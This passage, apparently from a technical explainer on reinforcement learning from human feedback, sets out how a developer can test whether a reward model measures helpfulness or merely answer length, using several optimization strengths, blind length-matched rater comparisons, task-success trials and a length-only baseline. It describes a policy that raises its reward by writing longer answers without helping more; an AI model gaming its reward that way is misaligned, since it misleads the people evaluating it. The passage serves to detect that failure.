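A developer can reduce both problems by choosing several strengths of optimization in advance, such as N = 4, 16 and 256 or three values of β, and starting from more than one reference policy. At each strength, raters compare the optimized policy's answers with equally long ones from the reference policy, without knowing which policy wrote which, and other participants try to complete real tasks using the answers. If the reward model measures helpfulness, the raters' preference for the optimized policy and the task success rate should rise with the reward, at least under light optimization, and the policy should beat one trained on length alone. If the reward and the word count rise while task success stays flat, the developer has trained a policy to write longer answers.
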